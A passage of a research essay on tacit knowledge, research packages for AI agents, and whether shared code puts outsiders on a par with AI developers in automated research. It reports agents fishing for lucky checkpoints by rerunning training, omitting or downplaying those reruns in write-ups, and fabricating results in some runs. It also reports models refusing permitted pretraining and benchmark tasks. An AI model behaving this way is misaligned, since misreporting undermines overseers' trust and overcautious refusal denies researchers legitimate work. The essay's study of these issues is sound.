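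*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 48 tasks from 13 areas of computer science, nearly all of them built from published code. The researchers deleted the part of each program that contained the original paper's contribution and gave the agent five hours to write something better. The agent could submit any number of versions and see their scores on practice tests. To pass, its final version had to beat the original code on every measure, including on tests the agent had never seen. Claude Opus 5.5 passed in 58 per cent of its runs. On 16 of the tasks, none of the 12 agents ever passed.

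At least one solution looks like a real research idea. The task was to improve a system that lets people read a database entry without the server learning which one. Originally, every reply included an extra value for each group of entries, although the reader needed only one of them, because asking for that value would reveal what the reader had looked up before. Meta's model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced all these values with two checksums, a method some disk arrays use to recover from two failed disks. The reader already knows the only two groups where its own values could be out of date, so two checksums are enough to work out the value it needs.

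No other passing solution shortened the messages nearly as much, yet GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a much smaller reduction. Mang and colleagues discovered the idea only by reading the agents' code. They could tell from the score that the program was good, but somebody with the right background still had to notice that it was original.

People also chose every question in these benchmarks and decided how to mark the answers. Agents have done worse without that help. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports on two unpublished research questions for which agents did all the engineering. The original researchers rejected both results.

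### What the successes share

In most of the successful cases, a computer could check the result by multiplying two primes, measuring a packing or timing a program. Such checks replace part of the tacit knowledge that Glasgow physicists needed to tell a good measurement of sapphire from a bad one. An outsider who can test a thousand changes automatically has less need for someone who knows in advance which will work.

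The receivers also had relevant experience, and most had enough computing power. ByteDance's DAPO team, which beat DeepSeek's score from an incomplete report, had both, as well as a clear target. Not every project needed much computing, and joining two proteins with an artificial link took very little. The target wasn't always clear either. OpenFold's developers could check their model's accuracy automatically, but they had to use judgment to decide which experiments would reveal how it learns. Experience is the condition with the fewest exceptions, although the kind of experience varied. Sharma's, for example, was in software rather than in the mathematics of packing circles.

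These few cases can't show which of the conditions is necessary. They are famous because they worked, and a group that downloaded AlphaFold 2 and got nowhere would have had little reason to publish. The conditions also mostly occur together, so their effects can't be separated. Nor does the amount of released code predict the outcome here. The groups that set the factoring records started with a complete program and produced no new method, while AlphaEvolve's imitators started without one and soon had useful results of their own. But the projects differed too much in difficulty for this to show that code is unimportant. With the training program, OpenFold's developers might have saved most of those 11 months.

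In a fairer test, researchers would give the same pipeline to randomly chosen groups with different levels of experience, give similar groups only the paper, and ask all of them to work on an unanswered question. If absorptive capacity is the main limit, the pipeline should most help groups that know the field but lack the time to rebuild the program.

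## What can be shared besides code, and what does it cost?

Besides code, a team can share its computing environment, intermediate results, failures, working conversations and members' time. The written material mainly conveys relational tacit knowledge, which someone could have explained but did not. Other kinds of tacit knowledge mostly take members' time to pass on, and the team has to spend that time again on every newcomer.

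| What the team shares | Kind of tacit knowledge it can carry | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Tested environment | Relational | Why the program needs those versions |
| Expected output of each stage | Relational | What to do when a number is wrong |
| Logs and failed runs | Relational | Ideas that nobody tried |
| Video | Relational, some somatic | How much care is enough |
| Instructions for AI agents | Relational | Habits the writer has never noticed |
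| Transcripts of agents' sessions | Relational, including details nobody thought to report | Reasons that nobody typed |
| A line to the authors | Relational | Answers to questions the newcomer does not know to ask |
| Visits and fellowships | All three | Judgment that takes years to form |
| Hiring | All three | What the rest of the team knows |

### Environments, expected outputs and failed runs

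A tested environment is either a ready-made copy of the software on which someone recently ran the program or an exact list of that software's versions. It takes little effort to share. In the computational social science experiment described earlier, a standard environment prevented more errors than better instructions did. AI agents may need it less than people do. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave agents 150 reproduction tasks from 15 machine-learning papers. The agents scored close to the maximum on easy tasks such as setting up the environment, even when they had only the paper and its code.

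Expected outputs for each stage help a newcomer find where a run went wrong. Suppose a pipeline should leave 1.2 million records after cleaning and reach an accuracy of 74 per cent. A newcomer who gets 71 per cent and knows only the expected accuracy has to check every stage. If the newcomer also knows the expected record count and sees 1.4 million records after cleaning, the fault is probably in the cleaning. Lu and Qi (2026) propose in *Agentic Publication Protocol* a file that lists the script, data and output behind each figure in a paper, along with anything that prevents others from reproducing it.

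They did not measure how much this list helps on its own. It also creates a risk that an agent will copy an expected number instead of computing it, so Liu and colleagues keep results in a separate folder that a checker can withhold. In their tests, agents made up results in three of 30 runs.

Logs of failed runs record what didn't work, which the final program leaves out. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 attempts by AI agents at research-engineering tasks and found that failures accounted for 90 per cent of the money spent. They then gave two agents the same five tasks and the same working programs to improve. One agent also had notes on what earlier agents had tried and why those attempts had failed, while the other had a polished write-up like a published paper.

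The agent with the notes made useful progress sooner on all five tasks. On one task, it settled on a good idea after 9 minutes, while the agent without notes took more than six hours to reach the same idea. On another, the agent without notes abandoned an approach and tried it again over five hours later.

By the end, though, the agent with the notes led on only three of the five tasks. On one of the other two, it kept to a design from the notes, while the agent without them found a way to compress the input that wasn't in the notes. When the researchers repeated the two lost tasks with an older, weaker model, the agent with the notes won both. Five tasks are too few to be sure, but failure records may help weaker models most and limit what stronger ones try. An approach that failed for last year's model may also work for this year's, so Liu and colleagues suggest recording which model made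 each attempt.

### What a camera can catch

Video should help most with ostensive knowledge, which people convey by showing. A film of the Moscow physicist at work would have shown the short suspension and the silk passing behind his ear, even if nobody had thought to mention them. Close-ups of a good band of grease and a thin one might also have helped, because the experimenters judged the amount by eye. A film would have helped less with the clamp, because the lesson there was to keep making tiny adjustments for days.

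Nature's editorial on tacit knowledge points to the *Journal of Visualized Experiments*, which requires scientists to film their techniques. In a comment below the editorial, the journal's publisher, who disclosed his interest, said that video avoids most reproducibility problems, but he gave no figures. In computing, a screen recording could show which charts an engineer checks while a model trains, but not why one looks wrong, unless the engineer talks while working.

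### Research packages for AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 would publish research in a form that AI agents can use directly. Lu and Qi would add to each paper an AGENTS.md file with instructions for a reader's agent on how to explain the work, rerun it and help extend it. Liu and colleagues would replace the paper with a package of four linked parts: the claims and reasoning, the code, a tree of everything the team tried, and the raw results. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) is an early case of such sharing. It describes an agent that chose its own research questions, and its five AI-written papers come with the agent's instructions and plans, a record of events, and the reviews and responses.

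Agents with Liu's packages scored 94 per cent on 450 questions about the research, compared with 72 per cent for agents with conventional materials. In the reproduction tasks they scored 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for agents with the paper and code. However, the researchers built those packages partly from lists of requirements that experts had written for marking reproductions, and they marked the agents against requirements of the same kind. The gain probably came more from the missing details that the experts had supplied than from the new format.

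Lu and Qi tested two agents on 11 quantum physics papers, one using their layout and the other using only the original files. An AI evaluator gave the agent with the layout an average of 9.25 out of 10 and the other 8.50. Most of the gap came from the scores for citing files, informativeness and honesty about limits. The average scores for accuracy were 8.9 and 8.7. Lu and Qi describe the advantage as small. They had also used six of the 11 papers to improve the layout.

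Larger tests of written instructions appear to give conflicting results. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written instruction files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average, which could easily be chance, and raised costs by up to 19 per cent. AI-written files slightly lowered the success rate.

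The agents did follow the instructions. They used one installation tool 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Many files also described how the project was laid out, but this did not help agents find the right place any faster. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to write down only what an agent could not learn from the project itself.

*SkillsBench* (2026) found a much larger benefit. It used 87 tasks to test "skills", which are written procedures an agent can load for a particular kind of job. Skills that people had selected raised the success rate by 16.6 percentage points on average, and short ones worked better than exhaustive documentation. The tasks came from fields such as manufacturing, healthcare and finance, where a procedure is more likely to contain something the agent does not know. That would explain the difference from AGENTS.md files,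 which often repeat what is in the code.

Instructions can still make performance worse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such skills, reports that in an earlier round of the same benchmark, models did worse on 16 of 84 tasks when given skills. When models wrote their own skills, success fell by 1.3 points, so the useful knowledge apparently had to come from someone who already had it. PaperRepro's list of conventions is a partial exception, because an AI system compiled it, though only after long practice on other papers.

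An agent also has to find the right instructions. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reran 84 of the benchmark's tasks. Agents succeeded less often when they had to decide for themselves whether to load a useful skill, and less often still when the researchers added irrelevant skills. A research group may therefore help an agent more by publishing two good pages of advice than by publishing hundreds of pages.

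### Transcripts

Transcripts of agents' working sessions may contain details that researchers would never have thought to report. When a researcher works through an AI agent, many of the rejected ideas and the reasons for particular settings are already in the conversation. Liu and colleagues built a tool that records the decisions, experiments and dead ends from each session when it ends, and marks whether the researcher or the AI suggested each one. The failure notes in their five-task experiment also came from transcripts, so it provides some evidence that transcripts help, although those transcripts were of agents working alone.

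Transcripts also have gaps. If a researcher glances at a chart and tells the agent to stop, the transcript records the order but perhaps not the reason. *Notes2Skills* (2026), which turns laboratory notebooks into instructions for agents, has the same limit. It tries to preserve the difference between what a scientist observed and only suspected, but does not claim to recover expertise that nobody recorded.

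### Questions, visits and hiring

Writing to a paper's authors takes little effort and can provide relational knowledge if they answer. Edward Raff had far more success reproducing papers whose authors replied to him, though other causes probably explain some of the difference. In the cancer biology project, many of the original authors gave no help. Lu and Qi hope that a paper's AI agent can answer in the authors' place. But an agent that has only read the files is a little like the go-betweens who knew all about the TEA laser but had never built one. An agent that has also run the experiments should do better.

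Visits have the best record for passing on the remaining tacit knowledge, because visitors can learn things they wouldn't know to ask about. Visits also build trust. The Glasgow physicists came to believe the Russian sapphire results within days of arriving in Moscow, without seeing a single high reading there. Fellowships and student placements last longer, but we can't tell from Collins's study of laser laboratories how much the extra time helped, because nobody assigned the laboratories to longer or shorter contact.

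Hiring someone from the original team transfers the most tacit knowledge, but it partly moves that knowledge instead of copying it, since the team loses a member. The evidence for hiring is also less direct. When Google released TensorFlow, firms that already employed people with AI skills gained value, but we can infer little from this about what one recruit from the original team would add.

### Reporting how hard it was

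Collins's own remedy is for a paper to include a second-order measure of skill, which is a report of how hard the experiment was to get working and how hard it remains. This takes only a few sentences. It does not teach the skill, but it lets a newcomer judge how long to keep trying. Collins had developed the idea with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone in a study of veterinary surgery.

Collins uses learning to ride a bicycle to show why newcomers need to know how hard a skill is. Someone who expected to learn in a minute would fall off a few times and start to doubt that anyone could ride one. A physicist told Collins something similar about the helium-neon laser, which takes great patience to line up: "if you didn't know that this laser could lase, you would never believe it". Newcomers also need to know whether a skill stays hard after the first success, as golf does.

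In Collins's specimen report, a team took 17 months to get its first result, over about 165 runs of roughly a day each. It now succeeds with most new samples in around 7 two-hour runs (range about 1 to 13), or about 14 hours in total.

A simple model shows how a newcomer could use these figures. If every run has the same chance p of success, then

chance of n failures in a row = (1 − p)ⁿ

For the practised team, p is about 1/7, so 20 failures in a row would happen only about 5 per cent of the time and would suggest that something was wrong. For a beginner as unskilled as the team once was, p is closer to 1/165, and 20 failures in a row would happen about 89 per cent of the time. These percentages assume that runs are independent, which real runs are not, because people learn from them. Still, a beginner who knew only the practised team's rate of 1 in 7 would probably give up much too soon.

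A report for a machine-learning pipeline might look like this. All the details are invented.

> It took us seven months to get this result for the first time. We made 212 small training runs and 9 full-size runs, 6 of which failed. Each full-size run took about 60 hours on 64 processors. On a new dataset we now usually need 3 full-size runs (range 1 to 6 over the last ten datasets), mostly to adjust the learning rate. With the published settings, 8 of 10 random seeds came within half a point of our score, and the other 2 fell four points short. A colleague from outside the project needed five weeks and asked us 11 questions before she got it working.

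An outsider can learn from the seeds that one bad run means little. The colleague's five weeks may be the most useful figure, because she started without the team's know-how. Software could count most of the runs, so the report would take little time to write.

Collins proposed such reports without testing whether they help. He conceded that admitting difficulty would look like weakness under the current conventions of scientific writing. A team with a doubtful result could instead exaggerate the difficulty so that other people's failures to reproduce it counted for less, though run logs would make this harder.

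### What the source gives up

A team does most of the work of producing written material once, however many people use it, but each visit takes additional time. When the Moscow physicist worked in Glasgow in 1999, the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in one week. Fifty such weeks would take him 4,500 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

The inventors of the TEA laser had this problem. One of them told Collins that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement. Demand for him at conferences and lectures stopped development for a full year. In Britain, the leading laboratory, Grimbledon, found the enquiries a burden. But sharing also had benefits. Grimbledon went on to perfect its own design, and useful information began to flow from Britain to North America.

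A team that shares more may also lose its competitive lead, which the smaller laser laboratories feared. Records of failed runs are especially sensitive. If most of a project's money goes on failures, a full record of them gives a rival much of what the team paid for.

Security is another reason not to share know-how. The Canadian defence laboratory that invented the TEA laser kept it classified for two years. Sharing transcripts carries newer risks because they can contain passwords, private notes and claims that the authors have not approved. Lu and Qi therefore ask authors to review the know-how their tool extracts from chat histories before publishing it. Liu and colleagues admit that their system cannot yet control in detail who sees the record of a team's attempts.

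### Can know-how be lost?

Know-how that only people hold can disappear when they retire or die. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), Mackenzie and Spinardi used this to dispute the common belief that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons. They argued that textbook physics would survive disarmament, but that designers also rely on judgment learned from experience and from one another. If no new generation learned it, anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to repeat much of the original learning.

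They pointed out that countries that set out to copy an existing design took longer than the original project, even though one had a detailed description and another had scientists who had worked on the original. Designers at American laboratories also insisted that their very large computer programs did not replace human judgment. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States, and the number was falling.

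This evidence has weaknesses. The copying countries also had to build whole industries, so it is hard to attribute their delays to missing know-how. The designers had an interest in seeming hard to replace. Mackenzie and Spinardi claimed only that reinvention would be much harder than people thought, not that it was impossible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of know-how as one part of a larger process that includes the unravelling of materials, institutions and shared meanings.

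In 2014 Revill and Jefferson described an opposite trend in the life sciences, where information and communication technology was making some tacit knowledge easier to get. Their summary calls this a "partial erosion of aspects of tacit knowledge", though Nature's editorial reported their view more strongly, saying that tacit knowledge was becoming explicit and barriers were being "demolished". They also warned that people who ignore tacit knowledge will misjudge the threat from biological weapons. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that assessments of AI still make this mistake, by overrating explicit knowledge and underrating both tacit knowledge and the work of combining many stages into one system.

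The two trends are compatible if they affect different kinds of knowledge. Better communication spreads knowledge that people could already have told one another, while judgment still fades when a community stops practising. A released pipeline can stop running as its libraries change, and the people who remember the reasons for its settings can move to other work. Good records slow the loss of what those people know, but somebody still has to run the pipeline and change it from time to time to maintain the skill.

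## Would shared infrastructure put outsiders on a level with AI developers in automated research?

Sharing code would probably not put outsiders on a level with AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models. It mainly saves engineering work, which AI agents are already making easier. Developers would still have far more computing power, and they can use new models before anyone else. But outsiders could do more research with shared code than they do now.

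### What automated research needs

In automated research, AI agents do most of the work, including writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Such research needs at least six inputs, and a code release fully supplies only one of them.

| Input | What it does | Does a code release supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Do the research, and are often also its subject | No |
| Computing power | Runs the agents and their experiments | No |
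| Pipeline | Prepares data, runs experiments and evaluates results | Yes |
| Data | Trains and tests whatever the experiment is about | Only if the team releases the data too |
| Know-how | Gets the pipeline working and finds faults in it | Partly, since code shows the choices but few of the reasons |
| Judgment | Decides what to try, what to drop and what to believe | Hardly |

### How much work does a release save?

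An example with invented numbers shows why the value of a release depends on what agents can already do. Suppose a project takes an outside team 100 units of effort. Engineering takes 40 of them, and the other 60 go on choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. A release that removes 90 per cent of the engineering leaves 4 units of it:

speed-up = (40 + 60) / (4 + 60) = 100 / 64 ≈ 1.56

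Now suppose agents have already cut the engineering to 8 units. The same release leaves 0.8:

speed-up = (8 + 60) / (0.8 + 60) = 68 / 60.8 ≈ 1.12

The release still removes nine tenths of the engineering, but this now saves 7.2 units instead of 36. Even a release that removed all of the engineering would give a speed-up of only 68/60, or about 1.13.

The starting figure of 40 is plausible. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, some researchers' descriptions of their work suggested that capable engineering agents might automate half their working hours. Much of this automation seems to have happened since. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that most people the newsletter's writer meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems. This is one person's impression, but it fits the benchmark results.

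The saving would recover if agents also sped up everything else. If the 60 units fell to 12, the release would cut the total from 20 to 12.8, and the speed-up would be 1.56 again. The speed-up depends on engineering's share of the remaining work, so the value of shared code depends partly on whether agents can learn to choose experiments as well as they write programs.

### Know-how that comes with the model

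The optimistic argument is that anyone who can use a model can use its know-how. A physicist who could hang a sapphire crystal properly had to visit laboratories one at a time to teach others, but if a model has learned how to rescue a failing training run, thousands of outsiders can use that skill on the same day.

There is some evidence that research skill comes with the model. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, randomly assigned people to use one of two models to speed up the same program for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was only a pilot, but the company Prime Intellect also found large gaps between models when it gave many of them the same research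 task. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results.

Agents can also improve public code quickly. *An apple-picking model for AI R&D* describes an agent that tried about 700 changes to nanochat, a public program for training a small language model. In about two days it found about 20 changes that together cut training time by about 11 per cent. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on nanochat by hand, said he had missed them. OpenRSI, an open research project, aims to provide shared platforms and tools so that more people can take part in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

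*Model access for third parties*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the most direct case that model access is what counts. It argues that getting outside safety researchers the same models as developers' employees should be one of the safety research community's top priorities. Employees can also fine-tune a model or build special software around it, but the post predicts that this will give them little advantage, because developers will already have tuned the model for their own research and that tuning should carry over to similar work elsewhere.

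The same post is pessimistic about whether outsiders will get this access. Developers may keep their best models to themselves or use them for months before release. The post illustrates the effect of a delay with projections from a forecasting model, in which the newest models speed up developers' software research 2.8-fold in June 2028 and models three months older speed it up about twofold. By February 2029, the figures are 84-fold and 9-fold. These projections are speculative, and the post says they probably overstate the gap, because much of what outsiders do is harder to speed up than software research. But a fixed delay does put outsiders at a greater disadvantage when models improve faster.

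Released models also come with safeguards that block some requests. According to the post, these would probably not matter much, but several people who replied disagreed. One said that safeguards had become a serious obstacle to research on controlling AI systems. Another said that Fable refused work on pretraining (a model's initial training on large amounts of text), even for toy models. A third had used Fable on several small networks without trouble, so the refusals seem inconsistent.

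Even outsiders who can use a model may not be able to use it enough. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers often share a single, rate-limited connection to a model. They quickly reach their usage caps and cannot finish large tests before the model comes out. Some now get days for testing instead of weeks. Sharing a test program would not give them more access or time.

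### What no public text contains

Language models learn mostly from text and can pass on only what they have learned, so Collins and Thorne's objection to them applies here too. A company's unwritten conventions and the lessons of its largest training runs are mostly missing from public text, so an outsider's agent can't look them up. An employee's agent can probably search the company's own code, logs and messages. If a developer trained a model on those records, some of the know-how might reach outsiders through the model, but they would have trouble telling which parts it included.

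Outsiders don't know much about how developers automate their research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the available information comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. For example, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller one, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' safety does not mention this.

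Researchers can learn some things about a method only by trying it on a large model. TokenFeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark, then flopped in the real world* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the stronger model reached its full potential, human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days. Both results came from small models that anyone can download. When Anthropic applied the best method to its own production model, the effect disappeared. Outsiders could have run the first part with released code and would probably have concluded that the method worked.

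Released code also goes out of date. In the NanoGPT Speedrun training contest, volunteers have set 77 records and cut the time to 1.4 minutes, according to *An apple-picking model for AI R&D*. Someone still using the first program would take over 30 times as long. The speedrun avoids this problem because everyone works on the code in public, but if a developer released its pipeline once and kept improving a private copy, the released version would go out of date.

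Companies that copy the leaders' ideas still have to do much of the experimenting themselves. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for training their final models. If these companies could have learned everything the leaders knew from published papers and gossip, they could presumably have skipped most of the experiments.

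### How unequal is computing power?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five developers were using in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of H100s, a type of Nvidia processor.

| Developer | Best estimate (H100s) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
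| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These totals include computing used to serve customers. Roughly half of OpenAI's computing went to research and training in 2025, and that share of its year-end total would be about 870,000 H100s. OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years, and the company planned to roughly triple its spending on computing in 2026.

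Nobody seems to have published a comparable total for outside safety researchers, but the size of individual projects gives some idea of the gap. One of OpenRSI's sample tasks needs 20,864 H100-hours per run, which OpenAI's research share could supply in about a minute and a half. At a typical rental price of $2.50 an hour, a run would cost about $52,000, and the project is asking sponsors to provide computing.

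Outsiders could in principle rent more compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that much of the world's supply was elsewhere. *Model access for third parties* predicts that outside safety groups will be able to spend billions of dollars, mostly from philanthropists, when AI is advancing fastest. At the same price, a billion dollars would rent about 46,000 H100s for a year. That is far more than any project described here has used, but about a twentieth of the compute OpenAI devoted to research at the end of 2025.

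The gap in computing power matters most for questions about very large models, where each experiment is expensive. A group that studies small models may gain little from a thousand extra processors if it can't think of a good experiment to run on them.

### Can agents supply the judgment?

In three recent tests, AI agents made the research decisions. They did best when they could score each attempt automatically and worst when they had to decide what would count as an answer.

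#### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. Its eight AI research tasks covered areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test wrote no code. It described each experiment to a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which carried it out and reported back. Each run had up to 40 hours on one H100 GPU.

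The researchers also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts used the same coding agent but had no AI help with designing experiments. At least two tried each task, and the researchers compared the models with the better or best attempt, using

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed / computing the model needed

for the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 came first of 20 models with an average of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

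For problems like these, then, an outsider can now buy judgment at least as good as a specialist's for a few hundred dollars. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of their final results has improved more slowly.

However, the tasks were unusually tidy, with fast, reliable scores and no need for more than one processor. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores. Models also did less to account for chance. In the best human attempts, people first measured how much identical runs differed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with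 a different random seed.

None of the 540 final submissions the researchers classified contained a component new to the published literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the result provides little evidence about whether people are more inventive. Forty hours on one processor may just favour sensible combinations of known methods.

Two details suggest that outsiders would not get quite the same judgment as insiders from the same model. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight tasks, so safeguards blocked an ordinary outside project. Opus 5.0 also chose better experiments when it generated more text while thinking, so a company that can afford to let its agents think for longer may get better decisions from them.

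#### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, working as agents, to devise a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

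On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method. The evaluators lowered this to 15 per cent after allowing for the method's slower training and excluding improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents reran nearly identical training several times, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 called its reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints" in its working notes but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

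Epoch AI then tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest by partly reimplementing SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

In one test, agents that knew a method still could not get it to work fully. A working program might have supplied what they were missing, which is a point in favour of releasing code. But the agents may instead have lacked persistence, and the test covered only one method.

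#### Answering an open question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, dropped the automatic score. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was trained on. Each agent had six days, full access to the web, processors for experiments and $3,000 to spend on AI models. Researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

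The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The literature reviews impressed them, and the agents had run hundreds of hours of experiments without human help on the engineering. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors' but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no such signal could, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

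Good criticism did not help the agents much. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI model budget unspent, so a lack of money for more thinking did not hold them back. Better code would probably not have helped much either, since they had managed the engineering.

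The tests covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the model failed in much the same way. The models in these tests are no longer the newest, and later ones may well do better, given how fast the *TasteVal* scores have risen.

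Anthropic describes its own experience more favourably. It says that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction when Claude does research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. This is compatible with the poor results on open questions if those few decisions are the important ones. For example, telling an agent on the first day to keep its best idea and test it properly is one decision out of hundreds, but it might have saved either of the rejected papers.

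If people keep making those decisions, a release will mostly help groups that already have experienced researchers, as the idea of absorptive capacity predicts. If models learn to make them, outsiders will get that judgment by using the models, and the remaining gap will come mainly from differences in computing power and delays in access.

### What if developers benefit too?

Sharing infrastructure narrows the gap between outsiders and AI developers only if it helps outsiders more. Epoch AI makes this point about companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power. A technique that helps everyone equally leaves those companies as far behind as before. Leading companies also read the academic literature and hire from smaller rivals, so knowledge flows in both directions.

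The effect of sharing code therefore depends on who releases it. A developer that publishes its own pipeline gains little, because it already had the pipeline, while outsiders catch up. In the worked example, outsiders with agents go from 68 units of effort to 60.8, the same as a developer with those agents and a finished pipeline would need. When an open project such as Marin publishes its work, developers can use it too. Suppose a developer gets ten results a month and an outside group gets one, and a shared tool speeds both up by 12 per cent. The ratio is still ten to one, but the difference grows from 9 results a month to 10.08. The outside group still gets more results than before, which may matter more if its purpose is to check the developer's work than to compete with it.

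Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a leading model's answers, mainly helps whoever is behind. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it could shrink a tenfold computing gap severalfold without closing it. Distillation requires access to the leading model's output, so released code alone would not be enough.

### Does sharing help safety research more?

Nobody appears to have measured whether shared code helps safety research more than it helps research that makes models more capable. The answer probably depends on what the code is for. A complete training pipeline is most useful to people who want to train models, and rival companies can exploit it better than a small safety group can. Software for testing models, monitoring agents or examining a network's inner workings should favour safety research more, although developers can use some of it to improve their products.

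There are two reasons to expect safety research to gain less from automation as a whole. First, its questions often lack a clear score, and agents have done worse on questions like that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Over 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The estimate for human researchers was 77 per cent. The researchers' preferences may be wrong, but outsiders who let a model choose their projects would be relying on weak advice.

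Second, safety researchers often need to study a model as well as use it. A reply to *Model access for third parties* argues that this requires fine-tuning the model and seeing its internal workings, which developers rarely allow outsiders to do with their best models. The usual substitutes are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best of them six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity skills in October 2026. With shared code, outsiders can study these models thoroughly, but Anthropic's experiment with weak and strong models shows that a finding from small open models may not hold for a large commercial one. To find out, somebody has to run the outsiders' program on the developer's model. The developer could run it, or let a visiting researcher do so, without releasing the model.
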